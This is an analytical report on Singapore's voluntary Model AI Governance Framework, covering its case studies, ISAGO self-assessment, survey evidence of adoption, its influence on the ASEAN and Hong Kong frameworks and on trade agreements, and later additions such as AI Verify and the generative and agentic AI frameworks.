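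IBM and Sompo have the same weakness, which is that people don't check the cases the model rates as safe. IBM's engineers at first checked every prediction about a batch of products, but later reviewed only the batches that the model rated as high-risk. Sompo, an insurer, immediately pays claims that the model rates as safe. Ngee Ann Polytechnic does the opposite and has people check the cases the model rejects. Which design is safer depends on which mistake does more harm. Paying a few false claims may be acceptable if it makes payment faster, but missing a money launderer is more serious.

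At HSBC, a neural network scores each loan applicant, and staff consider the score together with the applicant's debts, income and credit history before they approve or decline the loan. If a customer appeals, the bank reviews the reasons for the score. This process gives applicants more protection than a fully automated decision would, provided staff are willing to disagree with the score, but PDPC does not report how often they do.

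HSBC's case is weaker on communication. The bank was still only planning notices to tell customers about its use of AI, which made the right to appeal less useful. PDPC gives no reason for the lack of notices comparable to DBS's need for secrecy.

### Other results

Several of the remaining claims are also weaker than they appear. RenalTeam, which runs dialysis centres, asked nurses to predict over one month which patients would need hospital care, and AI Singapore ran the model on the same patients' data. The model's precision was 36% better than the nurses', meaning that a larger share of the patients it flagged did need hospital care. PDPC does not say how many hospitalisations the model missed, although it notes that both false alarms and missed cases can affect patients' lives. Nurses still make the final decision, which limits the danger.

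Sompo reports "100% fraud detection coverage", which means that the model processes every personal accident claim, not that it catches every fraud. Sompo's staff had already been reviewing every claim by hand, so the coverage was not new. PDPC describes AI Singapore's four projects as models that companies adapted or deployed, but VersaFleet had only a prototype that it might use later.

UCARE.AI reports that hospitals had received no complaints about its bill estimates. PDPC again says that automating the company's predictions avoids human bias, an argument the Non-Profit Working Group on AI had rejected the year before. The hospital group Parkway guaranteed the quoted price for six procedures, which is a more useful sign of confidence because Parkway stood to lose money if the estimates were too low.

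MSD's case is the most uncomfortable. The company used AI to estimate which employees were likely to leave and showed the results only to selected leaders and HR staff. To reduce bias, it excluded attributes such as gender and ethnicity from the model, but other data can act as proxies for them, and PDPC does not mention any test of the results by group. MSD tells employees when they are talking to its IT help chatbot, but PDPC does not mention the company telling them about their scores, so disclosure appears to have been weaker for the more sensitive system.

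Google's case gives the most convincing account of finding and fixing a problem. While developing its celebrity recognition tool, the company found that error rates differed across skin tones and traced part of the difference to incorrect labels in its test data. It changed how it classified skin tone and added manual labels, which improved the results. Google also restricted the tool to approved media customers and a fixed list of celebrities, which customers could not add to. These restrictions prevent surveillance more effectively than a promise of responsible use would.

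The published cases are almost entirely success stories, which the organisations supplied and PDPC chose to publish. Microsoft is unusual in discussing a public failure, its chatbot Tay, which it took offline soon after launch because users had taught it to behave offensively. No case compares an organisation that followed the framework with a similar one that did not. The time savings come from automation, and at Ngee Ann Polytechnic good governance reduced them. The cases are useful examples to copy, but they cannot show that the framework made AI safer or fairer.

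### Signs of actual use

The second volume has the best evidence that organisations used the documents themselves. The City of Darwin says it adopted the framework and piloted ISAGO for software that analyses footage from its CCTV network, which had gained 138 cameras. The software counts pedestrians and classifies vehicles, and staff review its reports. The city also began developing a short questionnaire to help other local governments assess their readiness for AI. PDPC wrote the framework for the private sector, so the city was not one of its intended users.

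Darwin says ISAGO "ensured" that the city followed stringent standards, which a self-assessment cannot do. PDPC does not publish the city's answers or name anything the city changed because of them. The only outside check in the case is a consultant's privacy assessment from December 2019, a month before ISAGO came out, which confirmed that the system did not use facial recognition. The 38% fall in commercial break-ins is not evidence for the framework either, because it compares the year to July 2020 with the year before and so includes the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

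AI Singapore went further and used the framework routinely. Its "100 Experiments" programme builds AI for companies that cannot find a suitable commercial product, and the companies contribute half of the resources. By October 2020 the programme had started over 50 projects. Its teams used a checklist that drew on the framework and ISAGO, and a committee of engineering heads met weekly to review applications. This could have brought the framework to dozens of companies that never read it. PDPC does not say whether the checklist led AI Singapore to reject or redesign any project.

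### Surveys of firms

The 2025 and 2026 surveys that cover AI governance in Singapore firms do not measure use of the Model Framework. They cover governance in general, and their questions differ from one survey to the next.

The Ministry of Manpower has the largest sample. Soon (2026), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms*, analysed a survey of 2,560 private establishments between January and March 2026. The Ministry's *Inaugural Release of Report on Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* reports that each had at least ten employees. The headline adoption rate of 28.5% includes the 7.4% that were only planning to use AI.

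The survey asked these firms what they had started or planned to support employees' use of AI. Among firms with fewer than 200 employees, 13.5% chose "Develop AI governance and related policies", compared with 37.5% of those with more than 500. Since 76.4% of the largest firms counted as adopters, about 29% of all firms of that size had started or planned such policies. A firm could choose this option even if it had only a one-page rule about chatbots or a plan that it never carried out.

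Consultants' surveys of executives give higher figures. EY (2025) found that 43% of its Singapore respondents, all senior executives, were actively investing in governance frameworks for the risks of emerging AI, compared with 50% worldwide. PwC reported that 47% of its Singapore respondents had a documented responsible AI framework and 43% had a cross-functional AI governance board. But only 30 of the more than 1,200 executives in PwC's survey were based in Singapore, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore accelerates in global AI race*, so the difference between 47% and 43% is one person.

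Company documents provide some evidence that the framework has directly influenced firms. Keppel, a Singapore asset manager, draws on the Model Framework and the European Union's AI Act in its *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines*, which it includes in mandatory annual training for employees. It does not say which parts came from Singapore's framework. Loh (2026), in *How Singapore's business leaders are positioning AI governance*, cites Keppel as one of the larger companies that manage the risks of AI as well as pursuing its benefits. In an exploratory study of public documents, he found little formal consideration of risk or responsibility among small and medium-sized firms. Small firms may have unpublished policies, but the ministry's survey also suggests that they are less likely to have any.

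## How far has the framework spread, and what has been built on it?

Judged by copied wording, the Model Framework has had its clearest foreign influence in Southeast Asia, where it shaped a regional guide that is also voluntary. Later documents can also cite the framework, copy its structure, or make its advice mandatory. Copied wording is much stronger evidence of influence than citations or similar ideas, because officials often list everything they consulted and governments were drawing on the same OECD and European principles.

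### The ASEAN guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. ASEAN (2024) wrote it for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, meaning systems that mainly predict, recommend or classify. The guide covers the same four areas as the Model Framework, with the same titles and almost the same wording. Both texts contain the same grammatical error in the phrase "organisations in setting its risk appetite".

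ASEAN also adopted the probability-severity matrix and the three levels of human involvement. PDPC had put reversibility and the feasibility of human involvement in a footnote to the matrix, and ASEAN moved them into the main text and kept the examples of high-speed trading and driverless vehicles. Annex A of the guide is a risk assessment template that ASEAN credits to ISAGO.

The guide borrows directly from the Model Framework. But Singapore developed the guide jointly with the other nine member states at the time, so foreign governments did not independently choose Singapore's text. The guide's introduction mentions the Model Framework only as an example of existing work, alongside the OECD's recommendation on AI.

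| | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Two | Seven, including security, privacy and accountability |
| Intended readers | Organisations that deploy AI | Developers, deployers and governments |
| Default level of oversight | None | Human-in-the-loop where harm is both severe and likely |
| Effects on jobs | Outside the scope | Firms should assess them and consider redesigning jobs |
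| Attacks on AI systems | Catastrophic failure outside the scope | Advice on threats such as poisoned training data |
| Self-assessment questions | 64 | 39 |

The default level of oversight fills one of the main gaps in PDPC's grid. ASEAN also sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk. Minimal risk requires low severity and low probability, while high risk covers high severity "and/or" high probability. Taken literally, these definitions put three of the grid's four cells in the high tier and none in the medium. An online shop that often makes harmless but unhelpful food recommendations would be high-risk, although PDPC uses the same kind of shop to illustrate human-out-of-the-loop oversight. ASEAN probably meant the two cells with one high and one low rating to be medium.

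ASEAN's advice on human reviewers is better than Singapore's. It warns of automation bias and asks firms to consider whether the AI's output is the only input to a decision or one of many. To illustrate human-over-the-loop, ASEAN also replaces PDPC's awkward example of a GPS navigator with a car whose driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

ASEAN made some of the self-assessment questions harder to answer with just a yes. It asks whether the firm has assessed costs and benefits, whereas under ISAGO it is enough to have considered doing so. It also asks which level of human involvement is appropriate. The template has a column for written responses, which would give a reviewer something to examine.

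ASEAN cut the questions on communication from sixteen to four. The four cover who the stakeholders are, whether the firm tells them about the AI, whether users can opt out, and how users can give feedback or make enquiries. None covers whether a person can have a decision reviewed, a question that ISAGO includes. Its omission is a serious loss for someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected.

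Three of the guide's six use cases come from Singapore: UCARE.AI, the Ministry of Education and the government's Smart Nation Group. The UCARE.AI case repeats the argument about human bias that the Non-Profit Working Group on AI rejected in 2019.

The Smart Nation Group's case is more informative because it describes a control that can stop a project. Government teams building products on large language models can experiment freely, but they need approval from a central working group before they test a product with outside users and again before full release. These internal government rules don't bind private firms.

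*From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) treats the ASEAN guide more as practical help for organisations than as a policy playbook for governments. The guide does advise governments, for example to fund research, train workers and set up a regional working group. But ASEAN lets each member state decide whether to follow it, and says the guide changes no one's legal obligations.

ASEAN had also recommended adapting the guide to generative AI. ASEAN (2025) published the result as a separate supplement in January 2025. The supplement's last two policy headings, on safety and alignment research and on AI for the public good, are also the last two in Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI.

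### Hong Kong and the digital trade agreements

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), issued its own model framework in June 2024. PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the second edition among its 33 main references, four of which are from Singapore. Its four parts cover similar ground to the second edition, in a similar order: strategy and governance, risk assessment and human oversight, the preparation and management of AI systems, and communication with stakeholders.

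However, Hong Kong's text uses its own wording and has no probability-severity matrix. Its middle level of oversight is "human-in-command", a term that appears in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines but not in Singapore's text. Its values and principles come from guidance PCPD published in 2021. Singapore's framework was clearly one of the sources, but the similar structure does not show how much PCPD took from it.

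Hong Kong's version also gives firms clearer answers. PCPD recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems and names uses that may carry higher risk, including assessing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding eligibility for welfare. Like PDPC, it allows much the same exception: a firm may choose the middle level of oversight if human-in-the-loop is not cost-effective or practicable. PCPD links many of its data recommendations to specific principles in Hong Kong's privacy ordinance, which are binding under Hong Kong law independently of Singapore's framework.

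Digital trade agreements show even less direct influence. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) on 12 June 2020. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed New Zealand, Chile and Singapore Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, the countries committed to adopting ethical governance frameworks for AI, with principles that include explainability, transparency and fairness. PDPC's first principle lists the same three words in the same order, but the agreement presents them as internationally recognised principles, and they were already common in AI ethics documents.

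The commitment also falls on governments, not firms, so a company that ignores the Model Framework does not breach DEPA. The draft that New Zealand's foreign ministry released before signature (MFAT, 2020) requires each government to report its plans and progress to a joint committee.

*Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, a page from Singapore's trade ministry, reports that South Korea joined the agreement in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026. Eight more economies, including China and Canada, have applied. DEPA could still spread the general idea of AI governance frameworks, but a new member can meet the agreement's AI commitment with a framework of its own.

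In March 2020, Singapore and Australia signed the *MOU on Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, which supports the development and adoption of ethical governance frameworks. It does not name Singapore's framework and creates no legally binding obligations.

Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) counted nine trade agreements with dedicated AI provisions, six of which specify no framework. The other three refer to the OECD principles or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. One of these is Singapore's agreement with the United Kingdom, which uses an international standard rather than Singapore's own framework.

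### From self-assessment to testing

Singapore left the 2020 text in place and added tools and guidance to supplement it. The first major addition was AI Verify, which IMDA released as a pilot in 2022 and made open-source in 2023. It addresses ISAGO's main weakness, which is that a firm can give a reassuring answer without measuring anything.

AI Verify combines software tests with process checks. ASEAN lists explainability, fairness and robustness as the principles with technical tests. A fairness test compares a model's outcomes across groups such as men and women. It produces figures, whereas under ISAGO a firm could just state that it had tested different groups. PDPC's account of Ngee Ann Polytechnic's admissions tool did not break down outcomes by group.

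Software cannot measure whether a company has assigned responsibility for a model or told customers about it. For principles such as accountability, transparency and data governance, AI Verify relies on process checks, in which the firm documents what it has done. These checks are closer to ISAGO, but the firm provides evidence as well as an answer.

AI Verify's results still depend on the firm, which chooses the system, the test data and the groups to compare. IMDA sets no pass mark. A lender could get a misleadingly good result by testing its model on unusually easy applications. The original toolkit mainly covers conventional models that classify or predict, so the 2020 framework's limits with newer systems remain.

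In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. NIST groups its recommended practices under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The crosswalk matches these practices to parts of AI Verify, so that a company working in both countries can reuse its documentation.

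The crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's framework saves duplicated work, but neither government has to accept the other's assessment, and a good AI Verify report does not certify that a company follows NIST's framework. Because the crosswalk concerns AI Verify and not the Model Framework itself, it is at most indirect evidence that the 2020 text has influenced American practice.

### New guidance for personal data, generative AI and agents

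PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision Systems*, from March 2024, link some of the framework's subjects more closely to the law. They keep its emphasis on accountability and on telling people how a system uses their data. They also explain when a firm needs consent to train a model on personal data, and when it can rely on the Personal Data Protection Act's exceptions for business improvement and research.

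The guidelines are advisory but the Act is binding, so a retailer that trains a recommendation model on customers' data without consent or a valid exception may break the law whether or not it has adopted the Model Framework. The Act's consent requirement covers only personal data, so it may not apply to a model that predicts machine failures from sensor readings.

Generative AI exposed a different gap. In the foreword to the second edition, Singapore's communications minister, S Iswaran, cited GPT-2, an early text generator, as a sign of how fast AI was advancing, but the practical advice was mainly for firms deploying predictive models. PDPC defined "AI solution providers" but treated them largely as suppliers from whom a deploying firm should obtain information.

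In May 2024, IMDA published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* jointly with the AI Verify Foundation, which it had set up to develop the toolkit with outside contributors. The new framework keeps the emphasis on accountability, data quality and transparency but has nine dimensions instead of the four areas. The additions include incident reporting, independent testing and ways to identify AI-generated content.

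The framework for generative AI also covers how responsibility is divided between the companies that build a general-purpose model and those that use it. Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot invents a refund policy. The bank can test the chatbot and restrict its answers, but only the developer can change how the model is trained. The later framework has advice for both companies.

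AI agents made PDPC's three levels of human oversight harder to apply. The levels work best when a system produces one decision that a person can approve, supervise or leave alone. An agent arranging a business trip might search for flights, open a company account, make a payment and email the traveller. Requiring approval for every step would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent, but approval only at the end would come after the payment.

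In response, Singapore launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. MDDI said it builds on the governance foundations of the 2020 framework. Human responsibility and risk assessment remain central, but the new framework also advises firms on how to limit what an agent can do and when a person must approve its actions. In the travel example, a company could let the agent search freely but require approval before it pays.

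Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that the agentic framework covers companies using third-party agents as well as those building their own. The 2020 edition excluded off-the-shelf software, so it partly left out companies that use AI built by others.

IMDA updated the agentic framework on 20 May 2026, less than four months after the launch. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version incorporates industry feedback and adds case studies and practices on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias.

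### Is the second edition still current?

The second edition remains Singapore's general framework for predictive AI. MDDI's January 2026 announcement describes it as a foundation, as does Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (30 July 2026). Stephenson Harwood calls it the framework for "Traditional AI", a label that took on its meaning only after generative AI became common.

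The framework remains voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists the agentic framework among Singapore's "non-binding, best-practice" documents, along with the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management, which were still a proposal when the agentic framework came out. Some of the framework's subjects, such as the protection of personal data, are also covered by legal duties, but those duties exist independently of the framework.

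These documents overlap. A bank whose AI agent helps customers apply for loans may need the 2020 framework for the credit model, the generative AI framework for the language model, the agentic framework for the agent's actions and the advisory guidelines for customers' data, as well as financial regulation. Each addition fills a gap, but a small company has to work out which ones apply.

### The dispute over voluntary guidance

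Officials have defended voluntary guidance mainly as a way to act before they know which rules will work. Tan Kiat How, who headed both IMDA and PDPC in 2020, argued in the foreword to the World Economic Forum's edition of ISAGO for a pragmatic approach at a time when there were "many more questions than answers". IMDA (2020) called the Model Framework a "living document, intended to be agile", which would develop as organisations used it.

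The agentic framework is good evidence for the claim about speed. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Singapore has been slower to update the 2020 framework. It revised the first edition within a year but has since preferred to write new documents, so known weaknesses such as the empty cells in the matrix remain.

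Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, writing in the National Law Review, support guidance "in lieu of regulation" for ASEAN because many of its markets are at an early stage of digital development. A detailed law designed for Singapore's banks might be too expensive for small firms elsewhere in the region, or for regulators with few AI specialists. This is a better argument for delaying uniform regional rules than for keeping guidance voluntary in Singapore, which has well-funded regulators and an advanced digital economy.

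Critics reply that companies can ignore voluntary guidance or use it to improve their image. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) argued more generally that ethical commitments can become an easy alternative to binding rules. Loh's exploratory study of Singapore companies' public documents fits the concern that many smaller firms don't engage with such guidance.

The concern about reputation applies even if governments act in good faith, because reputation is one of the incentives they offer. ASEAN says a regional compendium would help featured organisations "promote themselves as responsible AI practitioners" and inspire others to follow. That could work if customers could tell good governance from a good description of it. But when companies supply their own success stories and nobody checks them, a firm can gain the reputation without governing its AI well. AI Verify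 reduces this problem only if firms publish their results and outsiders can examine how they ran the tests.

Defenders can answer that existing law, which the framework leaves in force, provides the enforcement. The World Economic Forum's ISAGO notes, for example, that firms testing autonomous vehicles must follow Singapore's road traffic rules for such vehicles, and that companies whose pricing algorithms produce collusion may break the Competition Act. Regulators can act in these cases without a special AI law.

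The strength of this answer depends on the law behind it, and PDPC's main example of sector-specific rules is itself guidance. It is a set of principles for AI in finance that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in 2018. The Authority has strong powers over banks and can question them closely about their models, but no regulator supervises recruitment companies or online shops as closely.

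Existing law also leaves out some of the framework's most important advice. For example, PDPC suggests human review of fully automated decisions, but the Personal Data Protection Act gives consumers no general right to it, so a firm may be able to refuse a review without breaking the law.
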